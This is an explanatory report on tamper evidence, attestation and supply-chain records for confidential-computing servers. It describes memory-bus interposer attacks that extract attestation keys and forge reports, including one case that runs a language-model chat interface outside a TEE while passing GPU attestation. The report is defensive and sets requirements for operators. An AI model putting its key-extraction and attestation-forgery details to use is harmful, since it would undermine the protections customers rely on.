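# Physical tamper evidence for servers in hyperscale confidential computing

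## Confidential computing and why it depends on physical security

Confidential computing is a way of processing data on a machine whose operator cannot use software to read that data. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines it as protecting data in use by running the work inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment", and Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* repeats this definition. Data in use is data that a processor is working on. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with it. In a conventional server, the decrypted copy sits in memory, where any sufficiently privileged program can read it.

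Confidential computing matters most in the cloud. A hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs very large fleets of data-center servers, rents computing power to customers who never see the machines. Each server, or node, usually hosts several customers at once. A program called the hypervisor divides the node into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. In an ordinary cloud, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of all of them. Fleet size adds a practical difficulty because servers constantly arrive, break, go for repair and leave, and the operator knows the state of any one of them only through records and automatic checks.

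### What a trusted execution environment does

Confidential computing runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, requires a TEE to give some assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or alter the data inside it or alter the code. The consortium counts other programs, system administrators, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone with physical access to the hardware among these parties. The chip makers promise much less protection against people with physical access.

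Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protect only part of a program, so programmers have to split their applications in two. A confidential virtual machine puts a whole virtual machine inside the TEE and needs no change to the application. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how the processor handles a workload's data. It reads encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key that belongs to that workload, computes on it inside the chip, and encrypts the result before writing it back, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext.

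Encryption does not stop a hostile hypervisor from overwriting memory with an older encrypted copy, so AMD added a table that records the owner of every 4-kilobyte page. The processor uses this table to refuse any write by a program that does not own the page. Because the check happens inside the processor, it does not stop somebody from changing the contents of the memory chips directly with a device on the circuit board.

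### How attestation works

A dishonest operator could run a customer's program on an unprotected machine and simply claim that a TEE surrounds it. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and what software it has loaded, lets the customer check. One complete exchange appears in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), where a user's phone checks an AMD server before sending it messages to summarize:

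1. Each AMD processor holds a unique secret, fused into the chip. A small security processor inside the chip combines this secret with the version numbers of its firmware to produce a signing key. AMD certifies that key through an intermediate key, which AMD's root key certifies in turn.
2. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a hash of its firmware, operating-system kernel and start-up settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes.
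3. The phone opens a connection and sends a random number.
4. Software inside the virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys. The security processor then signs a report that contains the start-up fingerprint, the firmware versions, and hashes that cover the new public key and the phone's random number.
5. The phone, which has AMD's root key built in, verifies the signature and the certificates. It rejects revoked keys and outdated firmware, and it requires proof that Meta has entered this software in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare.
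6. If every check passes, the phone encrypts its messages so that only this virtual machine can read them.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, and the public key ties the report to this particular connection. Everything else depends on AMD's root key and the secret in the chip. Engineers call such a component a root of trust, because the other checks depend on the assumption that it is correct. Intel's chain of keys is longer. An Intel-written enclave on the server signs the reports, and another Intel enclave certifies the signing key with a key that Intel has certified (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

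Many servers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that serves as a separate root of trust. It holds keys and signs records of what the machine loaded when it started. As each piece of start-up software loads, the machine adds a hash of it to TPM registers that later software can extend but not rewrite. A TPM protects only its own keys and records, so it cannot replace a TEE. It is useful because its records describe the host machine, whereas the attestation of a confidential virtual machine describes the guest.

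Neither signature covers the condition of the case or the circuit board. Rezabek and colleagues point out that an attestation report also does not show where the machine is, and that an operator can produce a valid report from a server in an unguarded building. They propose adding evidence of location by linking the report to a TPM that the cloud provider has certified.

### Who has to be trusted for what

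The customer relies most heavily on the chip maker, which designs the processor, signs its firmware and must keep its keys secret. ANSSI counts the manufacturer, its suppliers and anyone strong enough to coerce them among the possible attackers. It also notes that, as of October 2025, none of the main confidential-computing platforms had gone through an evaluation under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware vendors from its threat model.

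The server maker builds everything around the processor: the board, the memory sockets, the network cards and the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that operators use to control the server remotely. The white paper that introduced SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020) classes the host firmware, the hypervisor and all external devices as untrusted, which formally excludes the server maker from the trusted parties. However, the server maker decides what sits on the board between the processor and its memory, so the customer still has to trust it, but only to deliver the board as designed.

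Confidential computing is meant to let customers stop trusting the operator, and it largely removes the need to trust the operator's software. But the operator still controls the building and the people who open the servers. It often also supplies some of the code inside the customer's virtual machine. ANSSI found that customers typically do not control the firmware that starts the virtual machine or the virtual TPM that records the later start-up steps. Confidential computing also does not guarantee availability, because a hypervisor can always refuse to run a guest.

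The customer has to check the reports, release secrets only after the check succeeds, and harden its program against a hostile host. Many customers also have users of their own. In an example from Rezabek and colleagues, a genomics firm or an online bank knows which cloud its workload runs in, but the people whose data it processes cannot confirm this cryptographically.

### Which physical attacks memory encryption stops

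Memory modules sit outside the processor and connect to it through a set of wires called the memory bus. An attacker who opens the server can cut the power, pull out the modules and read the remaining data elsewhere, which is one form of cold-boot attack. Under the vendors' design, memory encryption stops this attack because the attacker gets only one snapshot of ciphertext and no key.

An attacker can also leave the machine running and fit an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its socket, to record or alter the traffic. The encryption is much weaker against this attack because it uses no randomness. The ciphertext of each 16-byte block depends only on the key, the block's address in memory and the data, so a program that writes the same data to the same address twice sends the same ciphertext across the bus twice. A block that holds a yes-or-no flag and is otherwise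 constant has only two possible ciphertexts. An attacker who watches the bus long enough, and knows what the program was doing at one of those moments, can tell which is which from then on. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protections, calls the result a dictionary and says that the scheme works best when a physical attacker sees the ciphertext only once. Software can mix random values into the data, but it must vary them on every write, which takes extra memory.

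According to the same paper, Intel claims confidentiality, integrity and protection from replay (the substitution of old data for new) against software attacks. Against physical attacks, it claims partial confidentiality and no protection from replay. Integrity against physical attacks is absent in the standard mode and partial in a stronger mode, which stores a short authentication code with every 64-byte line of memory. The code takes space that would otherwise hold error-correction data, which makes the memory less reliable.

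Both vendors therefore exclude interposers from what they promise. AMD wrote in 2020 that attacks on the memory bus of a running machine were out of scope because they "require a significant level of local access and resources". Its threat table listed reading memory chips offline and actively corrupting the bus, but not passively listening to it. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) claimed strong protection against snooping on the memory interface. After researchers read encrypted data off the bus of a running server in 2025, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) resolved the ambiguity. It ruled out any mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP, and cited the 2020 threat table. Intel also excludes both devices that listen and devices that interfere, and advises anyone relying on a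 platform to understand how it is physically protected.

The exclusion is no longer easy to defend on grounds of cost, since Rezabek and colleagues put the price of the published bus attacks at under $1,000. The damage can also extend beyond the server that was opened, because some of these attacks extract attestation keys, and anyone with such a key can sign convincing reports for a machine with no protection.

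AMD has patched at least one flaw that an attacker could exploit only with physical access, though it maintained that the attack fell outside its threat model (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026). That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. The way a memory controller encrypts data is much harder to change in processors already in the field.

The Confidential Computing Consortium lists bus monitoring and the extraction of cold memory among the "basic physical attacks" that confidential computing should address. It excludes only long and invasive work, such as scraping a chip or probing it with an electron microscope, and acknowledges that vendors differ on the grey areas. The protection described in vendors' bulletins is narrower than this definition.

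AI accelerators add another gap. Meta acknowledges that the NVIDIA GPUs it first used, the Hopper generation, do not encrypt their memory or the links between GPUs. It argues that the memory sits in the same package as the processor, and that the memory and inter-GPU connections both run too fast for the sniffing hardware on the market. That argument is reasonable for today's equipment, but it gives weaker assurance than encryption.

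### The French agency's verdict

NVIDIA says that with its technology "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at a user's data, but ANSSI considers confidential computing in general not secure enough to protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers who face that threat to move to a provider they trust or run their own physically protected hardware. The agency still recommends switching on confidential virtual machines wherever available, as an extra layer that makes some attacks harder.

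Physical access is only one of its reasons. It also found that no cloud offering for confidential virtual machines let customers attest the full chain of start-up code, that side channels (indirect clues such as timing or access patterns) keep leaking information to a hostile host, and that researchers had regularly defeated these protections over a decade. Perfect control over who opens a server would remove only the objection about physical access. It would still be worth having, since the vendors have left data centre operators to deal with interposers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that, in the absence of a patch for one such attack, the advice was to run the servers in secure physical environments.

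### What tamper evidence adds

Tamper evidence is any measure that leaves a detectable sign after someone has opened or altered a device, whether or not it stops them. Numbered seals, lid sensors and photographs of circuit boards can all work, as long as someone later compares what they find with what they expected.

Detecting tampering after the fact cannot undo a leak, but it can protect customer data that the server has not yet received. If the operator finds a broken seal or an extra component before any data arrives, it can withhold the machine's certificate, and the attacker gains no customer data from the implant. Confidential computing suits this approach because a properly designed workload already receives its secrets only after a successful check. That check can also cover the condition of the hardware.

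Once a machine is in use, detection limits how long a breach lasts. If the operator inspects every server at an interval T and never misses a breach, one that begins at a random moment lasts T/2 on average and T at worst. Real inspections sometimes miss breaches, and if the attacker has copied an attestation key, the breach continues after the server is removed, until everyone who accepts that key stops accepting it. Detection also depends on the inspector wanting to find tampering, and an operator who opens its own servers can ignore its own alarms.

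### The life of a server

Different controls apply at each stage of a server's life. During manufacture, the server maker can sign a list of the components it fitted and record images of a known-good unit. The server then passes through trucks and warehouses that neither the maker nor the buyer fully controls, so seals and shipping records are needed to cover that period. On arrival, the operator compares the server with the list and the images.

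The operator then certifies the server by giving it the keys or certificates that admit it to the fleet. This is the last point at which the operator can find an implant and lose only the server. Once the server is in service, the operator relies on guarded rooms, lid sensors, logs and repeated attestation.

During a repair, a technician has a good reason to open the case and may replace a memory module, which is where an interposer would go. The lid sensor reports the same event whether the technician is repairing the server or tampering with it, so the operator needs a record of who opened it and why, and has good reason to recertify it before it takes customer data.

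Operators need to take as much care when disposing of a server as when receiving one. They have to destroy the storage and revoke the server's certificates, but the processor keeps the secret that its maker put there, so anyone who buys the processor second-hand can still use it to produce genuine attestation reports.

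## What memory-bus attacks showed about access to an open server

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker opens the server case and puts an interposer between a memory module and its socket. The attacks can work even when the processor, its firmware and the protected program are all genuine.

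Until then, projects relying on TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as feasible only with expensive equipment in a carefully controlled laboratory, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) had already tapped the memory bus of a machine running Intel's SGX to learn which addresses a protected program was using. *TEE.fail* cites their attack as costing around $170,000.

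### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which works on servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. Its interposer is active, meaning it interferes with memory traffic. It makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor does not protect. On Intel's third-generation Xeon processors, this gave the team unrestricted read and write access to memory that SGX was supposed to isolate. AMD acknowledges in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of its confidential virtual machines too.

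The device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team (2024), had led Intel and AMD to issue software fixes, but the new attack showed that the hardware was still vulnerable.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also targets third-generation Xeons with DDR4. Its passive interposer only records memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost below $1,000 with second-hand electronics and reports that the researchers extracted the key a server uses to sign its SGX attestation reports. The researchers told The Hacker News that the two attacks are complementary, with WireTap mainly breaking confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaking integrity.

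TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, again with equipment that cost under $1,000. The team was largely the same, with a member from the company Synkhronix (The Hacker News (2025)). They attacked Intel's fifth-generation Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. On the Intel machines they extracted attestation keys, which undermined both SGX and TDX. On the AMD machines they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had by then added Ciphertext Hiding, which stops a hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory but does not stop someone from reading the same ciphertext off the bus.

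Battering RAM and TEE.fail both required control of the host software as well as physical access to the server. AMD describes the Battering RAM attacker as privileged, and TEE.fail used a modified operating system to steer the protected program. In a large data center, different employees usually hold these two kinds of access.

### How repeated ciphertext exposes a key

Chuang and colleagues call the repeating ciphertext of server memory a step back from the older SGX on personal computers. Intel accepted this to raise encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The move to servers also removed the earlier integrity and replay protections.

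An observer who sees repeats cannot decrypt anything directly. The danger comes from programs that handle a secret in small pieces, as most signing software does. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, each signature uses a fresh secret number *k*. Let *d* be the private key, *h* the hash of the message and *n* a public constant. The signer computes a value *r* from *k* and publishes it together with

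*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*.

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange this and obtain the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*.

To compute *r*, the software usually takes *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group to pick an entry from a small table. Careful programmers make the timing and order of memory accesses identical for every *k*, which defeats many side channels. However, the value of the chosen entry still depends on *k*, and its ciphertext repeats when it passes through memory. An attacker who has built a dictionary of those ciphertexts can recognize the entry and learn a few bits of *k*. Chuang and colleagues needed only one signing operation to recover an Intel attestation key.

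The attack needs no bug in the victim's code, so auditing that code more carefully does not help.

### Why one stolen key matters elsewhere

TEE.fail extracted the Intel-certified key used to authenticate the enclave that signs reports. Anyone who has this key can approve their own signing keys and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, without running a TEE. The key came from a machine that Intel's scheme rated "UpToDate", so a customer who requires the latest firmware would still accept the forged reports.

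A cloud customer whose check accepts a report from any up-to-date Intel server is relying on every such server in the world, including one that a hobbyist bought second-hand and opened at home. Physical security at the hyperscaler's data centers doesn't protect against that server. The attacker still has to get the customer to connect to the wrong machine, but research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden suggests that deployed protocols allow this. His team tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to an encrypted connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

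The design of some services makes the damage worse. Chuang and colleagues examined Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million that uses SGX to keep its users' contracts confidential. All the machines that validate its transactions share one master key. The researchers read a single node's private key off the bus and used it to obtain the master key, without needing Intel's attestation keys. They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions inside TDX, could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

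NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing is exposed because it depends on the processor beside it. A customer who rents a confidential GPU has to check both the GPU and the confidential virtual machine that controls it. In the combined check that Intel documents for its attestation service, the two sets of evidence are collected independently. Intel's service verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verifier. Chuang and colleagues found that they could present the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. Using that attestation and a forged Intel report, they ran a notebook-hosting tool and a chat interface for a language model outside any TEE, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation. They didn't need to steal a key from the GPU because a real GPU elsewhere supplied a valid signature.

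The AMD result was narrower. The researchers extracted keys belonging to a program in the virtual machine, but did not report extracting the key that AMD's security processor uses to sign reports. The result still matters for services that generate their connection keys inside the virtual machine, because someone who steals such a key can impersonate that machine.

### What the vendors did

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM together, placing both out of scope. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the identifier companies use to track security flaws, so a company that manages risk by working through CVE entries would have found nothing to act on. Intel did recommend the stronger memory mode on its fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors. The authentication codes in that mode provide additional protection against attacks that manipulate memory addresses, such as Battering RAM,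 but not against a device that only records traffic on the memory bus.

TEE.fail appeared four weeks after Battering RAM. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), added the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors but did not change the company's position. Intel told the researchers that it could not update the memory encryption engine of existing processors through microcode, the low-level code that it can normally patch. AMD declined to mitigate either attack.

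Intel suggests that cloud providers and other server owners could identify the certificates they hold for a processor, to show that they control the machine and therefore how well it is guarded. Chuang and colleagues report that, since they disclosed the attack, some deployments have moved towards checking a server's location or cloud provider, and several blockchain projects are also building lists of approved individual processors. Proof of Cloud is one such remedy. For NVIDIA's customers, the remedy also starts with the processor, because the GPU's evidence is of little use unless the processor's report is sound.

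### A smaller device in 2026

By September 2026 the attackers' equipment had improved. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, present an active interposer for DDR5 that drops selected writes to memory. The processor then reads the old contents, which decrypt correctly, and cannot detect that they are out of date. On Intel TDX the team used this to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Intel and AMD again placed the attack outside their threat models.

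Authentication codes probably offer little help when a write never reaches memory, because the old data and its old code both remain there and still match.

Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky laboratory equipment and had to slow the memory bus, so an operator had some chance of seeing the equipment or noticing the change in speed. DDRop is a compact board that runs at full speed, costs under $200 and takes minutes to install. The researchers have released its design and code. An operator can no longer rely on noticing the device and has to detect the opening of the case instead.

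WireTap appeared at the peer-reviewed 2025 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, and DDRop is in that conference's 2026 proceedings. TEE.fail appeared as a poster at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

### Laboratory results and real data centers

All of these results come from researchers. The papers and the vendors' bulletins do not report anyone finding an interposer in a working data center, or a criminal or government using one. KU Leuven announced that its team had extracted information from "highly protected cloud servers", but the phrase appears to describe the type of server, not servers running in a provider's data center, since the method requires access to the motherboard.

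The lack of observed attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one. A passive interposer changes nothing that the server's software would normally record, and a forged attestation report passes the same checks as a genuine one. But laboratory tests leave out much of what makes an attack on a hyperscaler hard. The attacker has to find the server that holds the target's data, open it in a guarded hall, return it to service without raising questions, and control its host software. A company attacking servers it runs itself faces none of these obstacles, so the blockchain examples, where strangers operate the machines, are the most realistic.

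### Requirements for tamper evidence

The attacks imply different requirements at different stages of a server's life:

1. Between the factory and the data center, the operator needs evidence of access as well as evidence of implants. Somebody who intercepts a server could fit an interposer, make the server sign one report, and remove the device before sending the server on. Inspectors would then find a clean board with a copied key behind it. Nobody has demonstrated this in transit, but it requires nothing beyond what TEE.fail did in the laboratory. An unexplained gap in custody should therefore keep a processor out of the fleet even if the board looks perfect.

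2. On arrival, inspectors have to check the space between the memory modules and their sockets. A software inventory of components is unlikely to help, because a device that passes signals through has no reason to identify itself.

3. In service, the operator has to notice every opening of the case before the server next signs a report or receives a secret. Weekly inspection would leave a breach undiscovered for three and a half days on average, and one signature is enough to lose the key. Technicians normally change memory with the power off, so the sensor has to record openings while the server is unplugged, and the fleet's software has to refuse the server when it restarts until someone has inspected it.

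4. During repair, the operator has to match each opening to a repair order, inspect the memory sockets before the case closes, and treat spare memory modules with the same suspicion as new servers. It should also keep the technician who opens the case from controlling the host software, because Battering RAM, TEE.fail and DDRop all need both.

5. After disposal, theft or a failed inspection, the operator has to remove the processor from the list that customers accept, and do so quickly.

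6. Throughout, the customer's check has to ask whether a report comes from a processor on the operator's list. Without that question, the operator's seals and sensors protect its own servers while forged reports from other people's servers still pass.

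## Component records and chain of custody from factory to rack

A component record is a signed list of the parts a manufacturer put into a server. On arrival, the buyer compares the list with the parts the server reports. A difference means that somebody changed the machine on the way or that the list was wrong. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held the machine on the way, where, and in what state. A hyperscaler needs both, because a component record can reveal a swapped part but cannot show whether anyone opened the case.

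### What the factory records and who signs it

Dell offers component records under the name Secured Component Verification, and Dell (2020) describes how it makes them. Workers build the server to order, software collects data about the parts, and Dell turns the data into a platform certificate. The certificate is a signed list of components bound to the machine's security chip. The signing key stays in a hardware security module, a device built to use keys without releasing them. Dell keeps one copy of the certificate centrally and ships another in the server's BMC. The program is still running, and Dell's *Secured Component Verification (SCV)* page has a user's guide updated in March 2026.

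*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), practice guide SP 1800-34 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the BMC also generates a key pair and signs the certificate request itself. Dell therefore needs that particular BMC in its factory to issue the certificate, and a list of serial numbers would not be enough.

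Intel's Transparent Supply Chain program covers servers and laptops that other companies build. At the end of assembly, the manufacturer runs an Intel tool that produces two files. One contains the identity of the machine's TPM and the start-up hashes in its registers. The other contains the components' part, serial, batch and lot numbers and information about their sources. Intel signs both files, so the buyer relies on Intel's signature for facts that another company collected.

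Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) also issues a platform certificate at the factory. It adds certificates for two keys inside the TPM, one that permanently identifies the server and one that signs attestation reports. The table compares the three programs as NIST found them in 2022.

| | Dell | Intel | HPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects the parts list | Dell's factory | The server maker, with Intel's tool | HPE's factory |
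| Who signs it | Dell | Intel | HPE |
| Where the buyer finds it | In the BMC | On Intel's web portal, by serial number | On the server |
| What ties it to the machine | A key in the BMC, plus the identity of the TPM | The TPM | The TPM |
| What happens after a repair | Dell's technicians make a new list and Dell signs it | The buyer uploads the new configuration and Intel reissues the files | The guide gives no example |

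The signature identifies the company that vouches for the list, but the list is only as accurate as the scan that produced it. If somebody swaps a part before the scan, the false part is recorded as genuine and will match the record in every later comparison.

Firmware needs a separate kind of record, because a part with the right serial number can run altered code. The reference integrity manifest, a signed set of hashes of the firmware as shipped, is the industry's format for this. Diamond and colleagues left these manifests for later work. NSA's *TCG Component RIM* describes an extension of the format to individual parts such as graphics adapters and processors.

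### Inside a platform certificate

The *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), published by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, requires a platform certificate to include the names of the manufacturer, model and issuer, a validity period, the issuer's signature, and a reference to the machine's TPM. The component list is optional. The server's serial number is also optional unless the buyer wants to set up machines remotely. An issuer who includes the component list must give each part's class (memory or storage, for example), manufacturer and model, but may leave out the part's serial number.

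The standard classifies the component list as "not security related", so a certificate can meet the standard without including serial numbers. An attacker can then replace a memory module with another of the same model, and the comparison will still pass. A buyer who wants to detect such swaps has to ask for serial numbers in the purchase contract.

The Trusted Computing Group released version 2.1 in January 2026. It lets an issuer bind a certificate to roots of trust other than a TPM and indicate how it collected each part's description, so a verifier can more easily collect the same details in the same way.

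The binding to the TPM works through the endorsement key, which is unique to each TPM and which the TPM's maker certifies. In the 2020 format the platform certificate has no key of its own. It refers to the certificate of the endorsement key, and a verifier can follow that reference in four steps:

1. The verifier checks the signature on the platform certificate against the manufacturer's root certificate, which it should obtain separately from the server.
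2. It reads the endorsement key's certificate from the TPM, checks the TPM maker's signature, and confirms that the platform certificate refers to this one.
3. It encrypts a random secret with the endorsement key and sends it to the TPM. Only the TPM that holds the private half of the key can recover the secret.
4. It takes an inventory of the machine and compares it with the component list.

The third step stops an attacker from copying a genuine server's certificates onto a counterfeit. Diamond and colleagues describe such a challenge in Dell's tool, which makes the BMC prove that it holds the private key for its certificate. For Intel's tool, they mention only a comparison of endorsement key serial numbers, which on its own would not catch a machine that reports a copied number.

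The binding is also weaker on servers than on laptops, because a server's TPM is typically an add-on part. If the TPM sits on a removable module, an attacker can move the module to another board, taking the identity with it. Dell's certificate also covers the BMC's hardware identity, so the attacker would have to move the BMC too.

In confidential computing, the processor signs the attestation reports, but the platform certificate is bound to a different chip. The remedy proposed after the memory-bus attacks is for an operator to publish a list of its own processors. To do so, the operator has to read each processor's attestation identity during the same inspection and store it beside the platform certificate. Otherwise it has good records of the server and the processor, but nothing that firmly connects them.

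### Checks on arrival

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wants buyers to automate the inspection. Its *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends checking that each new machine has Secure Boot turned on, which makes the firmware refuse unsigned start-up software, that its TPM is present and active, and that its platform certificate is valid and matches the components. NSA recommends testing on an isolated network. It accepts random samples at first, but wants every machine tested once testing is automated. NSA wrote the guide for government bodies that operate national security systems, though nothing in it is specific to government.

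Dell's tool reports a failure and stops if the certificate's signature is invalid or the BMC cannot prove that it holds the key, because comparing parts against an untrusted list would be pointless. If the certificate is sound but the parts differ from those listed, the tool reports a mismatch and logs the expected and detected parts.

Many mismatches will have innocent causes. A reseller may have added memory without updating the certificate, and Diamond and colleagues warn that good machines will fail if an administrator loads the wrong set of manufacturer certificates. NSA tells buyers to handle both problems by contract, requiring resellers to record their changes and treating any machine that fails as defective and returning it.

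A hyperscaler that suspects interdiction, the interception of equipment in transit to alter it, would do better to keep the server instead of returning it, leave it switched off, and have someone examine the board. Returning the server would give away the only evidence, and the next shipment may take the same route.

### NIST's demonstration

NIST built a working version of this process in its laboratory, first with laptops and then with servers. Dell contributed a PowerEdge R650, HPE a ProLiant DL360, and Intel a server based on one of its own boards. Seagate added three hard drives in an external enclosure. The NSA supplied HIRS, a free prototype that validates platform certificates, and other companies supplied firmware scanning, asset tracking and alerts.

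The design is meant for buyers who cannot trust the delivery route. An administrator started the new server over the network, so that the checking software ran on a clean operating system instead of the one that came installed. For the Dell and HPE servers, a script then ran the manufacturer's tool and collected the result. If the server passed, the system recorded it and its parts in the asset database under a unique number. A firmware scanner from Eclypsium took a baseline reading, and later scans checked for changes from it.

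A firmware baseline taken on arrival is good at catching later changes. But if someone altered the firmware before delivery, the altered version becomes the baseline, and the scanner has to detect it another way. Eclypsium's scanner flags unexpected or outdated versions at the first scan, which helps against known firmware but less against an implant that reports the original's version number.

The Seagate drives supported more verification than any other part. Each one has certificates and private keys from its manufacturer. Intel's tool sent the drive a challenge, checked the signed answer, and then asked for signed hashes of the firmware the drive was running. But the tool compared these hashes with values the project team had received directly, and a buyer would need values that Seagate publishes.

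The testers also checked whether the system would catch mismatched records and altered hardware. Intel's tool rejected both a component file from a different machine and the wrong platform certificate. The testers changed a virtual machine's virtual hardware to imitate a swapped part, and the monitoring system detected the change. When they took the cover off an HP laptop, it locked until an administrator released it.

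The guide describes no test in which anyone replaced a physical part in a server, copied a serial number or fitted an implant. Diamond and colleagues say that their analysis was not a red-team exercise and that some of the tools were proofs of concept. The demonstration is good evidence that buyers can combine different manufacturers' records in one process, but much weaker evidence about how well that process would stop a capable attacker.

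### Recording a legitimate repair

If a memory module fails a year after delivery and a technician replaces it, the next comparison with the factory record will show a mismatch. An operator that learns to ignore these mismatches would also ignore those caused by tampering.

The standard's answer is the delta platform certificate, which contains only the changes. It refers to the certificate before it and marks each part as added, modified or removed. The expected contents of the server are then a running calculation. Let *E*₀ be the set of parts in the factory certificate, and let *R*ₙ and *A*ₙ be the parts that the *n*th delta certificate removes and adds, counting a modified entry as one of each. Then

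*E*ₙ = (*E*ₙ₋₁ \ *R*ₙ) ∪ *A*ₙ,

where \ means "without" and ∪ means "together with". The server passes if the set of parts it reports, *S*, equals the latest *E*ₙ. Any part in *E*ₙ but not in *S* is missing, and any part in *S* but not in *E*ₙ is unexplained.

An issuer may not use a delta certificate if the TPM has been replaced or altered, because the whole chain depends on the TPM. If the TPM is soldered to the main board, replacing the board therefore requires a new factory-style certificate. A delta certificate must keep the manufacturer's name, model and expiry date of the original.

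Diamond and colleagues, who used delta certificates on laptops, note that the machine's owner usually issues them. This is convenient for a hyperscaler, which repairs its own servers, but it lets any insider who can sign a delta certificate certify a swapped part. The technician who fits the part should not be able to sign its certificate, and the signer should check the new serial number against the warehouse's stock list, not the server's report.

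According to an older Dell reference guide for its BMC, component verification did not cover resellers or part replacement. By the time of NIST's work, Dell's technicians could update the component record in the field. Coverage still depends on the server model, and Dell publishes a compatibility matrix of the components it verifies on each.

### An added device with no identity

Suppose a server has sixteen memory modules and a certificate listing all their serial numbers. While the server is in a warehouse, someone opens the case, removes the module from slot 3, fits an interposer, and reinstalls the same module on top of it. When the server arrives, the operator runs every check.

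| Item | Factory record | Reported on arrival | Actually in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 3 | Module 4471 | Module 4471 | Module 4471, on an interposer |
| Other 15 slots | 15 modules | The same 15 | The same 15 |
| TPM | Endorsement key K | Endorsement key K | Endorsement key K |
| Start-up firmware | Hash H | Hash H | Unchanged |
| **Result** | | **Match** | **One extra device** |

A memory interposer, a board fitted between a memory module and its socket, does not appear in the server's component inventory. A small chip on each module stores the module's part and serial numbers, which the server's firmware reads at start-up and passes to the inventory software. The interposer has no such chip and connects the wires from the module's chip straight through, so the firmware reads the genuine module's numbers and the inventory still matches the factory record. The interposer also changes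 no firmware, so the hashes in the TPM stay the same.

In the notation above, the operator has confirmed that *S* = *E*, but it wants to know whether *P*, the set of things physically in the server, equals *E*. Software can only give it *S*. NIST's testers did not try an interposer, so this result follows from how the tools work, not from an experiment.

An attacker who replaces a module can often copy the old serial number to the new one, because many modules store it in an ordinary rewritable memory chip. BadRAM, the KU Leuven team's 2024 attack, depended on rewriting that chip so that a module misreported its size.

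*Platform Security Services Overview* (Cabre, Chaudhari and Chowdhury) describes Intel's plan to extend Transparent Supply Chain beyond the TPM. It uses DICE, which gives a component its own cryptographic identity, and SPDM, a protocol through which the component proves that identity and reports its firmware. NSA also advises buyers to prefer parts that support such protocols. These identities would make copied serial numbers much less useful, since a copied number comes without the private key.

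A cryptographic challenge would not reveal the interposer in slot 3, because the module there is genuine and would answer correctly through it. To exclude a device in the middle, the processor and the module would have to encrypt and authenticate the memory traffic between them with a shared key, which would mean changing the memory system rather than the component record.

A successful check therefore shows only that the manufacturer signed this list for a machine with this TPM, and that the parts that report an identity match the list. The operator can find a part that reports no identity, such as an interposer, only by looking inside the case, either by eye or by comparing images of the board with a golden reference. Neither method helps if the attacker has already copied a key and removed the interposer.

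### Packaging, carriers and seals

Custody records are meant for that last case. NIST's demonstration covered only protections that the customer can verify electronically, which excluded custody records, tamper-evident packaging, locked trucks and guarded warehouses. A buyer who follows the guide completely still has to design this part without its help.

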